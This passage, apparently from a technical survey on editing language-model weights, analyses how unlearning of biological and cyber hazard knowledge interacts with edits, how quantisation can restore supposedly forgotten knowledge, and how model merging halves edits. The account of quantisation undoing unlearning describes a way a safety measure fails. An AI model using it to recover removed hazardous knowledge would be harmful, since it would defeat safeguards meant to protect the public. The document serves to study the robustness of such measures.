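The same study combined edits with unlearning, which trains a model to lose specified knowledge, in this case knowledge of biological and cyber hazards that was unrelated to the edits. The share of edits that worked depended heavily on the unlearning method. With RMU, which disturbs the model's activations on the unwanted topic, at least 96% of the edits worked, whether editing or unlearning came first. Gradient difference trains the model to predict unwanted text badly while preserving its predictions on other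 text. With this method, in the worse order, only 32% of the edits made by fine-tuning worked, compared with 44% of the LoRA edits and 53% of the MEMIT edits.

Quantisation can also undo unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that it can restore knowledge that a model had supposedly forgotten. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the problem with the width of a rounding step. If the weights of a matrix range from w_min to w_max and each has N bits, the width is

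Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2ᴺ

All weights that round to the same value form a bucket of width Δ. If the old and new values of a weight fall into the same bucket, quantisation erases the change. With weights between −1 and 1, Δ is 0.125 at 4 bits and about 0.008 at 8 bits. A change of 0.01 always moves a weight to another bucket at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the weight has a 92% chance of staying in the same bucket, if weights are spread evenly within the buckets.

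*QUAIL* concludes that the quantised models become indistinguishable once this happens to enough weights, but the arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. In the 4-bit example, the other 8% of weights jump by a full step of 0.125, so the average change is still 0.01. Rounding adds noise by replacing a small, even change with a few large jumps. A behaviour might survive this if it depends on the sum of many small changes, but might not if it depends on their exact pattern.

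Larger weight changes are more likely to survive the rounding in quantization, so *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* proposes unlearning with a large learning rate. It restricts the updates to the most relevant weights so that the model's other abilities suffer less.

The same calculation applies to behaviour edits. The strongest edits that Perin and colleagues tried were 5% as large as the matrix, so the typical entry changed by about 5% of the size of a typical weight. If the largest weights are four times the typical size, a 4-bit step is half the typical size, or ten times the typical change. About 90% of the entries would then round to the same value as before. Rounding could also erase a small change from fine-tuning, because it acts on the weights however they were computed. Glass and colleagues say that quantisation could weaken a steering edit, but they did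 not test this, and the results above on compressed edits are all for edits to facts.

### Merging

Merging combines the weights of two models that started from the same checkpoint. Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not include it in their experiments, but the algebra shows what happens to the weights. Suppose one operator applied a scaling edit to a matrix W and another fine-tuned W into W + F. The average of their two matrices is

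W + (a/2) d(dᵀW) + F/2

The merged model contains the edit at half strength. An amplification with a = 0.5 becomes one with a = 0.25, and an edit that removed a direction fully now removes half of it. Averaging also halves a change made by training, so it gives neither family an advantage. The effect on behaviour won't necessarily halve, because the model's response isn't proportional to the edit's strength and F may also strengthen or weaken the behaviour.

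Adding the two weight differences to W, instead of averaging the models, keeps both at full strength but brings back the risk that they interfere, as happened when Perin and colleagues combined several traits. An operator who averages the models can restore the edit's lost strength afterwards. For an edit with a = 0.5, scaling the merged matrix along d with a strength of 0.2 returns the original part to full amplification, because 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. This also amplifies any output of F/2 along d, so the operator would have to measure the behaviour again.
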